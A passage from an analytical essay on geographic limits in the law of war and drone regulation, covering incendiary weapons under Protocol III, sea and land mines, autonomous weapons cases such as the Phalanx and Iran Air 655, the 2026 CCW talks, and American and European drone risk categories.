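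The same problem affects the larger claim that Protocol III ended the bombing of towns with napalm. Armies now have guided explosive bombs that destroy most targets with less risk to their own reputation, so they might have abandoned napalm even without the protocol. The protocol probably helped make incendiary attacks on towns shameful, but nobody can say how many attacks it prevented.

### Aircraft, artillery and the American reservation

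The stricter rule for aircraft made some sense in the 1970s, when negotiators had in mind napalm dropped in large quantities from planes. Human Rights Watch (2024) argues that any concerns behind the distinction are no longer relevant, and that Israel's recent air-burst munitions were launched from the ground. Incendiary weapons cause the same burns whether they come from the air or the ground. Aircraft may now even be more accurate, since a guided bomb can land within a few metres of its target while a salvo of unguided rockets spreads over several hectares.

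Drones make the distinction between air-delivered and ground-launched weapons look even odder. A small drone that drops a thermite grenade from ten metres up is delivering it from the air, so the absolute ban applies, while an artillery crew ten kilometres away can use the exception. One advantage of the distinction is that investigators can usually tell from the remains of a munition whether it fell from an aircraft or was fired from a gun, whereas it is much harder to check whether a target was "clearly separated" from civilians. Extending the air rule to all delivery methods would keep the simple test and remove the anomaly, but it would also prohibit some attacks on isolated targets that would have hurt nobody.

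The United States considered the absolute ban too strict. When it joined in 2009, it reserved the right to use incendiary weapons against military objectives in concentrations of civilians where it judged that they would cause fewer casualties or less collateral damage than the alternatives. American officials had in mind targets such as a store of biological weapons, where intense heat could destroy contents that an explosive bomb might scatter over the neighbourhood.

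Suppose an explosive attack on such a store would kill 20 civilians and an incendiary attack would kill five. Protocol III forbids the incendiary attack and leaves the explosive one to the general law. If the store is important enough for the explosive attack to be lawful, the treaty steers the attacker towards the option that kills more civilians. Any limit that covers one weapon in one kind of place has this weakness, because it does not govern what the attacker will use instead.

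Several European governments objected that the reservation was incompatible with the treaty's purpose, and their argument also had merit. The reservation leaves the judgment to the attacker, who usually has to make it in a hurry and with poor information about who is in the surrounding buildings. It brings back the case-by-case weighing that the second paragraph was written to exclude. An attacker can also wait, use ground troops or leave the target alone, so the comparison between 20 deaths and five may omit the best option. A narrower exception for stores of chemical and biological agents would have covered the American example without letting attackers rely on their own estimates in every town.

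### Sheltering among civilians

If attackers may not burn depots in towns, defenders have a reason to put depots there. This standard objection to protecting places is partly right. The residents bear the risk, though they didn't choose to have a fuel store next door.

The law also puts duties on the defender. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, prohibits using civilians to shield military objectives. It also requires each side to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. If the defender breaks these rules, the attacker still has to protect the civilians. This is fair to the residents, but it lets the defender keep most of the advantage it gained by breaking the rules.

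Protocol III gives an army little reason to move a depot into a town, because the depot would be safer from incendiary bombs but still exposed to the explosive bombs that most attackers would use. The incentive to shelter among civilians grows with the share of an attacker's weapons that a rule covers. If autonomous weapons had to stay away from civilians and an army relied on them for most of its strikes, towns would shelter its enemy much better than they do today.

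An enforced limit could make this worse by being predictable. A defender with a depot beside a market has to guess whether a human commander will attack it. But if software always turns back when it detects a certain number of civilians, the defender can work out that number by watching a few aborted attacks. The attacker could reduce the defender's advantage by keeping human-controlled weapons available for such targets, under the general law, but removing it entirely would also remove some of the civilians' protection.

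### What the 2026 Review Conference did

States have had many chances to fix Protocol III. In 2010, after the Israeli attacks in Gaza, they discussed incendiary weapons at their annual meeting for the first time since adopting the protocol. The International Human Rights Clinic's *Government Positions on Protocol III on Incendiary Weapons* quotes later conference language that noted concerns about "the offensive use of white phosphorus against civilians" and recorded that there was no agreement. The protocol had its own agenda item in 2017 and 2018, until Russia blocked its renewal. In 2021 Ireland's proposal for informal consultations also failed, largely because Russia opposed it.

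The Review Conference in November 2026 did no better. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the Turkish news agency Anadolu, in *Israel's use of white phosphorus in Gaza, Lebanon violates international law*, that several countries asked for dedicated discussions over the following year on the harm that incendiary weapons do, particularly white phosphorus, but that a few countries opposed this and the conference rejected it. Talks on autonomous weapons, by contrast, were extended for two years.

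The proposal was only to hold a discussion, so its failure suggests that the text is unlikely to be changed. The convention works by consensus, which allows one or two governments to hold up a large majority, as Løvold describes in the case of autonomous weapons. Protocol III still has the definitions that states gave it in 1980, when nobody had to consider drones carrying thermite.

Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic want states to take the subject to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote, or to a separate conference. They think a complete ban on incendiary weapons and on weapons with similar effects would do the most good. But a treaty won't bind states that refuse to join it, and the states that used white phosphorus in Fallujah, Gaza and Yohmor had not joined Protocol III at the time. Supporters hope that a ban would shame outsiders too, though the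 lapse of Israel's 2013 undertaking suggests that shame can lose its effect during a war.

### Sea mines and fenced minefields

Protocol III relies on somebody looking at the target before attacking. Mines explode without anyone looking, so the rules for mines had to protect people in another way.

The 1907 Hague Convention VIII deals with contact mines at sea, which explode when a ship touches them. Article 1 forbids unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring. A designer can meet the second requirement with a switch that the pull of the mooring cable holds in the armed position. If the cable snaps, the switch moves and disarms the mine.

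This is close to a mechanical geofence. The mine has no map and cannot tell a warship from a ferry, but it can detect that it has left the place where its owner put it. Losing the signal from the cable also disarms the mine, which is a safer response than that of a drone that continues its mission after losing satellite positioning.

The rest of the convention is weaker. Article 2 forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, so a navy can avoid the ban by claiming a second purpose. The "primarily designed" test has the same flaw, because both tests depend on a purpose that the user or the maker gets to describe. States must do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless after a limited time. If they stop watching the mines, they must announce the danger zones, but only once military needs permit.

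The rule about drifting mines has not kept the sea safe either. In September 2022, during the war in Ukraine, a drifting mine in the Black Sea blew a hole in a Romanian minesweeper. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for the mines adrift there. A limit built into a mine protects people only if the manufacturer installs it and it still works after years in salt water.

On land, the main rules are in Amended Protocol II, the CCW's 1996 revision of its restrictions on landmines. Most states have since banned anti-personnel mines under a separate treaty, but the protocol still matters for those outside the ban, such as China, India and Russia. It gives armies two options for anti-personnel mines laid by hand or from a vehicle.

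One approach is to limit how long a mine can work. At most 10% of the mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If an army lays 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may be left undestroyed after 30 days, and up to ten may still work after 120 days.

The other option is to use mines that last and keep people away from them. The army must mark the perimeter with signs that anyone about to enter can see, have soldiers monitor the area, and put up a fence or other barrier that keeps civilians out. Before it abandons the area, it must clear the mines, unless it hands the area to another state's forces that agree to maintain the protections. For up to 72 hours, an army may go without the marking and fence for mines that fire fragments in one direction, if the mines are right beside the unit that placed them and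 soldiers are watching the area.

The fence solves a problem that Protocol III leaves open. A mine can't recognise a civilian, so the army keeps civilians out of the minefield. The boundary is physical and fixed, and a surveyor can map it. But it needs a permanent guard, and the scheme fails when the guards have to leave. The mines protocol excuses an army from these duties if enemy action has forced it out of the area and made compliance impossible. Families often start to cross the fields at that point, either to escape the fighting or to go home.

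Protocol III, by contrast, sets a boundary that moves with civilians, so nobody has to keep them behind a fence. This suits wartime better because refugees can't be expected to stay in a marked area. But a fixed map can't show the whole zone, just as it can't show an unannounced crowd beneath a drone.

A map can also show a town without showing whether anyone still lives there. Article 1 refers to *inhabited* towns and inhabited parts of cities, so a town may no longer count as a concentration of civilians once all its residents have left. An army could still treat the town as closed, which would protect anyone who had stayed behind but rule out some lawful attacks. To protect the people who left, it would need to know which road they took.

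## Where could an autonomous weapon lawfully be used?

No treaty in force lists the places where an autonomous weapon may attack. Protocol III covers only incendiary weapons, so the general law of war applies to each attack with any other weapon. Most of that law's rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977. Customary law binds countries outside that treaty, such as the United States and Israel, to similar basic rules.

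### What a commander has to judge

*Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, and rules out weapons whose effects they cannot limit. *Proportionality* requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Protocol III drops this test for air-delivered incendiary weapons. *Precautions* require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low. The attacker must also call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive.

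None of these rules mentions the size of an area or the length of a mission. They depend on what the commander can reasonably expect beforehand. At the last session of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, Singapore's delegate said that the law is forward-looking and does not demand perfect prediction, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

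A commander can predict less reliably what a weapon will encounter when it searches a larger area or for a longer time. Suppose a commander wants to destroy army trucks with a weapon that picks its own targets. Surveillance shows no civilian trucks at launch, but similar-looking ones enter at a rate of one per 100 square kilometres per hour. A weapon that searches 4 square kilometres for 20 minutes will encounter an average of 4 × 1/3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.013 civilian trucks, or one every 75 missions. A weapon that searches 400 square kilometres for ten hours will encounter an average of 40. The surveillance is still nearly accurate when the weapon fires on the short mission, but on the long one the commander relies almost entirely on the weapon's ability to tell civilian trucks from army trucks. If it wrongly attacks 2% of the civilian trucks it encounters, it will hit an average of 0.8 per long mission.

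A long mission also makes proportionality harder to judge. A bridge worth destroying at dawn may have no military value by noon because the enemy column has already crossed it. Soldiers may surrender, or the two sides may agree to a ceasefire. A pilot who learns of such a change can turn back, but after launch operators can't recall a weapon that has no radio link, so they can't carry out their duty to call off the attack.

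Lawyers still have to decide whether a ten-hour mission is one attack or many. If it is one, a commander could weigh the total expected harm against the total advantage, and might then justify a mission that includes a strike nobody could justify alone. The ICRC holds that the user must judge every possible strike in advance, which would prevent this. Additional Protocol I supports the ICRC's view for towns, where it forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives as a single target.

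The size of an area is only a rough guide, though, because a commander may be able to predict what a weapon will encounter on 400 square kilometres of sea ice better than on one shopping street.

### The same gun at sea and in a city

The Phalanx, an American gun that defends warships against missiles, is about the easiest autonomous weapon to justify. Its radar searches for fast objects approaching the ship, and in automatic mode it fires at them without a sailor's approval. Its range is about 1.5 kilometres, so it covers about 7 square kilometres, and each engagement lasts seconds. In January 2024 the destroyer *Gravely* used one to shoot down a missile that Yemen's Houthi movement had fired.

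Even at sea, the Phalanx has made mistakes. In 1991 a Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett* fired at decoys that the battleship *Missouri* had released, and some rounds hit the *Missouri*. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target, though both crew members survived. Both errors endangered friendly forces. Using a weapon far from civilians makes them less likely to be hurt by its mistakes, but does not make it more accurate.

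The US Army later mounted the same gun on trailers to protect bases in Iraq, including Baghdad's Green Zone, from rockets and mortar shells. Rounds that miss at sea fall into the water, but over Baghdad they would have fallen on people, so the army used ammunition that destroys itself in flight. Distinction was no harder than at sea, because a mortar shell in the air is always a military objective. The location did affect proportionality and precautions, because fragments still fell on the city. But a shell that got through could also have killed people, including civilians, so using the gun may well have been safer than leaving it off.

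Border sentry guns raise the opposite problem, because their targets are people. South Korea has tested such guns for the Demilitarized Zone, a strip about 4 kilometres wide between the two Koreas that is closed to nearly all civilians. Location is not enough to identify a target there, because people crossing from the north may be defectors rather than attacking soldiers. In November 2017 a North Korean soldier ran across the line at Panmunjom while other North Korean soldiers shot at him. A gun that fired at anyone coming south would have shot at him too, although the law protects a soldier who is clearly surrendering.

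The maker of the Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun, told the BBC in 2015 that its original version could fire by itself, and that every customer had asked for safeguards. The company then required a human operator to approve firing. A fence and warning signs, like those around a minefield, would keep out most farmers but would not help a gun recognise surrender.

Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack, cover far more ground than either kind of gun. Israel's Harpy can search for over two hours, then dives into a radar whose signal matches its stored list. Such a search is lawful in an empty desert if the list contains only military radars. In a city, the Harpy could identify the radar correctly and still kill people in the flats beside it, because it homes in on the signal and does not check for civilians nearby. An air defence crew can also drive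 its radar into a town after the Harpy has taken off. The user would therefore have to choose a search area with no towns in it, or know before launch that no radar could reach a town before the search ended.

### Iran Air 655

These comparisons favour the sea, but civilians sail on it and fly over it. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas in Iran for Dubai. Seven minutes later, as the airliner climbed inside a published air route, the cruiser fired two missiles and destroyed it, killing all 290 people aboard, 66 of them children.

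The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and ships and can guide missiles to them. Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that crew members reported it as descending towards the ship. The investigation blamed stress and the crew's unconscious distortion of data to fit what they expected. One operator had linked the airliner to a signal used by Iranian military aircraft, probably because his equipment was still querying the area around Bandar Abbas airport, which both civilian and military planes used. The flight had left 27 minutes late, and a sailor who looked for it in a timetable missed it.

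Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, so this was not an autonomous attack, but it supports both sides of the argument about autonomy. Software that used the recorded altitude would have detected that the plane was climbing, but software that relied on the wrong identification signal might have fired anyway. The attack is clearer evidence about limits by place. A rule that allowed attacks on aircraft anywhere over water would have permitted it, while a rule that barred the weapon from attacking aircraft in the published air route would have prevented it. The second rule would also have left the ship open to a fighter flying along the same route.

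The missile's range also mattered. A ship's missile that can travel 150 kilometres covers about 70,000 square kilometres, roughly 10,000 times the area the Phalanx covers. An area that large over a busy strait will nearly always contain airliners.

Clearing the area in advance can also fail. In December 1988, during an exercise near Hawaii, an American aircraft launched a Harpoon, a missile that finds ships with its own radar, at a target vessel. The navy had warned shipping to stay away, but the Indian merchant ship *Jagvivek* had left port before the notice reached it and strayed into the range. The missile locked on to the *Jagvivek* instead, and although it carried a dummy warhead, the impact killed a sailor.

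### Limits on area, time and targets

The ICRC wants a treaty to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians and to limit the area each one covers, how long it operates and how many strikes it makes. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that in almost any realistic combat situation, these weapons would pose a significant risk of illegal attacks, including attacks on wounded and surrendering soldiers. The Panmunjom defector is a good example of the problem.

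The ICRC would limit weapons aimed at objects to *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus can become a military objective by use while it carries soldiers, but it may be a civilian bus again before the weapon strikes, whereas a tank remains a military objective. This restriction would prevent many errors that arise when a target's status changes during a long search, but it wouldn't prevent errors of identification. The *Vincennes* crew, for example, believed they were firing at an F-14 fighter, which is a military objective by nature.

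The rule requiring that civilians be absent would protect people the most but would also be the hardest to apply. Taken literally, it would forbid using an automatic gun to shoot down a rocket headed for a hospital, because there are civilians below. Singapore's delegate described air defence against threats that arrive within seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene meaningfully. An exception for intercepting munitions already in flight would solve most of this problem. It should include conditions on falling debris, which could hit the people below.

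A narrower exception would be enough for ships. A navy can usually justify automatic fire at a missile a kilometre away, but it would need much better evidence about the traffic before letting a weapon search the whole strait.

### What happened to the "defined perimeter"

From 2024 to 2026, governments negotiated possible rules in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons' expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, would have prohibited the use of such weapons if the user could not anticipate and limit their effects as the law of war requires. Under its measures for human control, states should restrict the types of targets, duration, "geographical scope" and number of engagements, and should limit operation to a "defined perimeter" and to military objects.

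The draft required a perimeter but set no maximum size and did not say who would draw it, so a perimeter around a whole province would have satisfied the wording. Still, the requirement would have been more useful than a general promise to keep the weapon under control, because a commander would have had to fix a boundary before launch, and an investigator could later have compared it with the place of impact.

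The wording then got weaker. According to the ICRC, the draft no longer contained the restriction to military objectives by July 2026. That restriction had been in the same item as the perimeter. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty told delegates on 1 September that the draft still included limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements, but she did not mention a perimeter.

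During that week the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, circulated new suggestions. The ICRC asked him to restore the reference to the number of engagements, and pointed out that the measures set no precise limit on area or time. It also noted that the word "can" meant users had to be able to apply certain limits, but did not necessarily have to apply them. Bangladesh objected that "can limit" and similar phrases risked making safeguards optional. Canada replied that the measures were not existing or cumulative obligations.

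The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The day before, In den Bosch described part of the text on measures as essentially in line with the group's 2023 report, according to a second United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The 2023 report had recommended that states limit duration, geographical scope and scale "when necessary".

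The agreed text probably kept the limit on geographical scope as one of the measures available to states and dropped the "defined perimeter", but delegates' statements don't make the exact wording clear. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting the following week, France listed subjects missing from the text, such as legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. It did not list a limit on area. Panama, however, regretted the loss of some practical guidance on human control, and Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

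The Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of safeguards from a draft UN agreement. One was a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement on AI* (2026) reports that the newspaper relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still describes the adopted text as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

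None of this created a binding limit on area. Hours before the adoption, according to a third United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the text created no new obligations and that "must" referred only to duties each state already had. A country could endorse the whole text and still launch a weapon over a city if it considered the attack lawful under existing rules.

### Two more years, and the case for existing law

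The Review Conference on 21 November 2026 gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. It put off the main dispute, whether the instrument would be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, until the drafting is finished. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. JURIST reports that, by the count of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start by the end of 2026.

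Russia's delegate had said at the September meeting that the law of war already applied fully to weapons that use AI, and that Russia did "not see any convincing arguments" for additional preventive restrictions. He argued that such weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

The United States was more cautious at the same meeting. It praised the agreed text and called for further work on how existing law applies to these weapons, and for voluntary exchanges between states about how they comply with it. JURIST reports that by November the United States was arguing for voluntary, non-binding norms over immediate treaty prohibitions.

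A serious argument for this position is that existing law already forbids launching a weapon into a crowded town when the commander can't limit its effects. The law also adapts to circumstances in a way that a fixed cap on area couldn't. A cap of 10 square kilometres would stop a weapon from hunting warships across an empty stretch of ocean but allow it to search the centre of Paris. And if autonomous weapons became more accurate than tired soldiers, banning them near civilians could lead to more civilian deaths.

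But this flexibility also helps careless commanders. As with white phosphorus, investigators can establish where a weapon exploded much more easily than what the commander expected, especially if only the attacker holds the records. Even under a limit by place, they would have to show that no human chose the target, which they can rarely tell from wreckage, so such a limit would work best with a duty to keep launch records.

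The claim about accuracy is also a prediction, and the user of a weapon is poorly placed to judge it impartially. Existing law is probably enough to condemn the worst attacks afterwards, but it gives a commander very little help in deciding beforehand whether two hours is too long for a weapon to operate over a particular valley.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States has its own geographic requirement in Directive 3000.09, which is still in force. A weapon that can't keep to the time and area its commander intends has to stop or get input from its operator. If the enemy has jammed the radio link, it has to stop.

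The directive therefore requires a reliable boundary but does not limit where a commander may put it. If a commander intends to search 10,000 square kilometres for a day, a weapon that stays inside that area for that time meets this requirement. The directive restates the commander's duty to obey the law of war but contains no separate rule for cities.

The Pentagon's policy comes closest to a limit by place in its exemptions. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before use. Weapons that a human supervises and that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden attacks by missiles or other objects are exempt. This exemption covers the Phalanx but not a loitering munition that picks its own targets over enemy territory. The Pentagon thus already treats local defence differently from a roaming search, although it opposes an international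 limit by place.

The directive is an internal policy, so it is also easy to change. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, and a civilian whose house was hit outside the intended area can't enforce the directive in court.

### Who answers for an attack outside the permitted area

According to the December 2025 draft, states and individuals remain responsible at all times, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Which individual is responsible depends on why the weapon left its permitted area.

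A commander who drew the boundary around an inhabited town, or launched a weapon knowing that it drifted, is the obvious person to prosecute. Criminal courts usually require intent or knowledge, though the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians. An officer who hid a known fault from the commander could also be guilty. If the enemy spoofed the weapon's position, the commander's guilt would depend on whether the interference was foreseeable and what the commander did to prevent it.

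The hardest case is a fault that nobody knew about. Commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But a weapon is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime, so this rule doesn't cover the fault, and there may be nobody to convict even if it kills dozens of people.

The state is easier to hold responsible in principle, because international law attributes to it everything its armed forces do in their official capacity, even when they exceed their orders. But the state may argue that an honest and reasonable mistake about a target breaks no rule, and an undetected software fault might count as such a mistake. A state that chose to send a weapon out of human reach should have to pay for the damage whether or not the mistake was lawful, because the victims had no say in that choice, though no treaty on autonomous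 weapons requires this yet.

The courts gave little help to the families of the passengers on Iran Air 655. The families sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis, but an American appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, in 1992. The court held that American law bars claims over combat activities in wartime, and it extended that protection to the companies. The navy did not punish Captain Rogers. Iran also took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

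In March 2022, a Soviet-designed military drone flew from the war in Ukraine across Romania and Hungary and crashed near a student dormitory in Zagreb. Croatian investigators found that it had carried a bomb. Russia and Ukraine both denied launching it, and Croatia could not hold either country responsible.

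## How do drone rules sort airspace and ground by risk?

Weapons law leaves most judgements about place to the commander, whereas drone regulators try to make them in advance. They publish maps, population thresholds and minimum distances, so an operator can usually work out before take-off which rules apply over a given street. Most of these rules are meant to stop drones from falling on people or hitting other aircraft.

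### Two dangers, two maps

The collision over the Potomac showed that the air can be dangerous even where nobody is on the ground. A drone that crashes in a bean field at the end of a runway is unlikely to hurt anyone, but while flying there it could hit a plane taking off or landing. Crop-spraying planes also work a few metres above farmland with hardly anybody on it. A city centre has thousands of people below, but few crewed aircraft come within 100 metres of the ground there, except near heliports.

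Some zones reduce the risk of collisions in the air but not necessarily the risk to people on the ground. *Part 108*, the proposed American rule for flights beyond the operator's sight, would let drones fly within 50 feet of power lines, bridges and railway tracks if the owner agrees. Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots, explains that crewed aircraft rarely fly so close to structures. People may still be below, for example where a power line runs past back gardens.

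The two dangers also overlap, because a collision over a city drops wreckage on it. Under Part 108, the population on the ground would therefore help determine which aircraft gives way. A drone would normally have priority over a crewed aircraft. According to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), it would lose that priority if the other aircraft was broadcasting its position, was taking off or landing, was in the controlled airspace around a busy airport, or was over the most densely populated kind of area.

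More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments on Part 108 discussed this idea. Critics said it would confuse pilots, and Flying Magazine's *FAA Seeks More Feedback on Consequential Drone Rule* (2026) gives the example of a pilot who has priority one minute and has to yield to drones the next. I think this is a good objection, because pilots can't see from the cockpit where a population threshold is crossed. Broadcasting their position would solve the problem for most pilots, but the aircraft owners' association AOPA points out that more than 17,000 American aircraft have no electrical system to power the standard transmitter. The FAA wants to allow cheap battery-powered devices instead, but AOPA doubts that they will be available and affordable in time.

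### The five American categories

Part 108 would divide the country into five categories by population. According to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), the FAA proposes to take the population figures from LandScan USA, a map from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The map divides the country into cells about 90 metres across. According to Flying Magazine, Category 5 covers anywhere within half a mile of a cell containing at least 2,500 people. The other categories presumably count people by cell too, although Pilot Institute's summary, the source of the distances and requirements below, refers only to "groups".

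| Category | People nearby | Equivalent density in a 90-metre cell | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No group of 10 within a mile | Under 1,200 per sq km | Stay 50 feet from bystanders |
| 2 | 10 or more within a mile | 1,200 per sq km | No control links on unlicensed radio frequencies |
| 3 | 25 or more within a mile | 3,100 per sq km | Also coordinate flight plans with other drones |
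| 4 | 100 or more within half a mile | 12,300 per sq km | Also hold an operating certificate |
| 5 | 2,500 or more within half a mile | 309,000 per sq km | Also detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting, and avoid creating a hazard to people below |

The densities come from dividing each threshold by the area of a cell, and they are high because that area is only 0.0081 square kilometres. A cell needs only ten people to reach Category 2, and three neighbouring farmhouses could hold that many. Category 5 requires about one person for every 3 square metres, which is typical of office towers.

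The distances matter as much as the thresholds. A circle with a one-mile radius covers about 8 square kilometres, so a single apartment block with 25 residents can put an area 1,000 times the size of its own cell into Category 3. A small drone that fails at an altitude of 90 metres while flying at 30 metres a second falls for about 4.3 seconds and lands roughly 130 metres further on, ignoring air resistance. A one-mile margin is wide for that kind of failure, but it makes more sense for a drone that loses its link and keeps flying.

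The category also determines what kind of permission an operator needs. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) lists the limits for *permits*, the simpler kind. A delivery company could fly up to 100 drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms) each, in Categories 1 to 3. Farm drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (600 kilograms), but only ten could fly at once, and only in Category 1. Larger fleets, heavier delivery drones and denser areas would require an *operating certificate*. Operators with a certificate would face more FAA oversight and need a formal safety management system and an approved training programme. Every operator would also need FAA approval for the area where it intended to fly.

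None of this is in force. Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, and Ryan reported on 3 December that the draft had been under White House review since 10 July. The FAA estimated in an environmental review that deliveries under Part 108 might begin one to two years after the rule is published, because the industry must first write technical standards and the agency must accept them. Until then, operators depend on individual waivers and exemptions.

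### Zones and risk classes in Europe

European law separates restricting airspace from assessing the risk to people on the ground, which the American proposal partly combines. Member states use the *geographical zones* of Regulation 2019/947 to restrict airspace for reasons of safety, security, privacy or the environment. A state can close a zone, require permission to fly there, or admit only drones with certain equipment, such as a transmitter that broadcasts their identity. A zone over a marsh may exist to protect nesting birds, so a crash there wouldn't necessarily hurt anybody.

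To get authorisation for a riskier flight, an operator has to assess the risk of that operation. The usual method is the *Specific Operations Risk Assessment*, or SORA, written by an international group of aviation regulators called JARUS. The current version, 2.5, starts with a *ground risk class* that depends on population density and the drone's size and speed.

A drone up to 1 metre across that flies at up to 25 metres a second is in class 2 where there are fewer than 5 people per square kilometre. The class rises by one at 5, 50, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 people per square kilometre. A drone up to 3 metres across that flies at up to 35 metres a second is one class higher at every density, because a crash affects roughly ten times as much ground. The smaller drone over a town of 3,000 people per square kilometre is therefore in class 5, and so is the larger one over a village of 300. The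 classes simplify the expected-harm calculation, since each one represents about ten times as many people hit per crash as the class below.

An operator can lower the class with measures such as a parachute, or by showing that most people below are indoors. If the class is still above 7, the method no longer applies and the drone needs certification closer to that of an ordinary aircraft.

SORA rates the air separately from the ground, on a scale from *a*, where meeting a crewed aircraft is extremely unlikely, to *d*, around major airports. Low flights outside controlled airspace are normally rated *b* over countryside and *c* over towns. The ground and air ratings together give one of six assurance levels. These correspond roughly to how often the operator may lose control of the drone, from once in ten flight hours at level I to once in a million at level VI.

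### One delivery drone in three places

Suppose a company delivers small packages with a drone that is 1.5 metres across and flies at 30 metres a second. AVweb's *FAA Reviews Wing Drone Delivery Expansion In Houston* describes a similar real service, whose drones carry up to 5 pounds and usually fly 150 to 300 feet up.

Over farmland with 20 people per square kilometre, about 160 people live within a mile of the drone. If at least ten of them share a LandScan cell, the flight is in Category 2. Otherwise, it is in Category 1. The company could fly there with a permit. Under SORA, the drone has ground class 4 and air class *b*, which puts it at level III. That level corresponds to about one loss of control per 1,000 hours.

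In a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre, the average cell holds 16 people, so there is almost certainly a cell with 25 within a mile, which puts the suburb in Category 3. DRONELIFE (2025) also describes Category 3 as suburbs and subdivisions. The same permit is enough, and the main new requirement is to coordinate flight plans. SORA is much stricter, because the ground class rises to 6 and the air class to *c*. This gives level V, which allows only one loss of control per 100,000 hours.

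If the regulator accepts one reduction for shelter and another for a parachute, the suburban ground class falls to 4 and the assurance level to IV. A better parachute would not lower the level further, because air class *c* requires level IV even where the ground is nearly empty. To lower it, the company would have to reduce the risk of meeting other aircraft.

Under the American rules, a school with 300 pupils could put everything within half a mile into Category 4. This would happen if the pupils brought one cell above 100 people and the FAA used LandScan's daytime counts. The company would then need an operating certificate to serve 2 square kilometres of ordinary houses. If the FAA used night-time counts, the school would count as empty and the permit would be enough, even for a delivery during the lunch break.

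Now suppose 60,000 people fill an open-air stadium covering 4 hectares. That is 1.5 million people per square kilometre, which puts the drone's ground class at 8. Nobody is indoors, so shelter doesn't lower the class, but a parachute could bring it down to 7, which leads to level VI. SORA therefore doesn't rule out the flight, but the company would have to show that it loses control of the drone only about once in a million hours. The member state could also close the stadium's airspace for the evening with a geographical zone.

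The American proposal, described in the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, forbids flights over large open-air gatherings, such as concerts, sporting events and crowded parks, however reliable the drone is. A long-standing security restriction has also kept drones at least 3 nautical miles from major stadiums during big games. This closes an area of about 97 square kilometres around a crowd that occupies 0.04 square kilometres.

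The flat ban is easier to understand and probably safer. But "crowded parks" will be difficult to apply, because there is no published schedule for crowds on a sunny Sunday afternoon, as there is for a football match. The ban creates a contextual zone, and the company has to find out for itself when a park has become crowded.

### Closing the air over particular sites

A refinery may have few people on its grounds, but a drone that crashed into it or attacked it could cause a disaster. In 2016 Congress told the FAA to create a way for operators of such sites to request drone restrictions. The FAA (2026) proposed one in May 2026. DRONELIFE (2026) reports that the agency extended the comment period to 5 August after receiving almost 500 comments.

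To get a standard restriction, a site would have to belong to one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy or chemicals, and show that it needs the protection. The FAA would also consider whether the site had taken reasonable steps to protect itself, such as controlling access on the ground. AVweb's *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure* says a standard restriction would generally cover the applicant's own property up to 400 feet.

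Many commercial drones could still cross the restricted airspace if they broadcast their identity, took the shortest practicable time and notified the site. The restriction would mainly keep out hobbyists and drones that don't identify themselves. A *special* restriction, for sensitive federal sites and others facing a credible threat, would require permission from both the responsible agency and the FAA.

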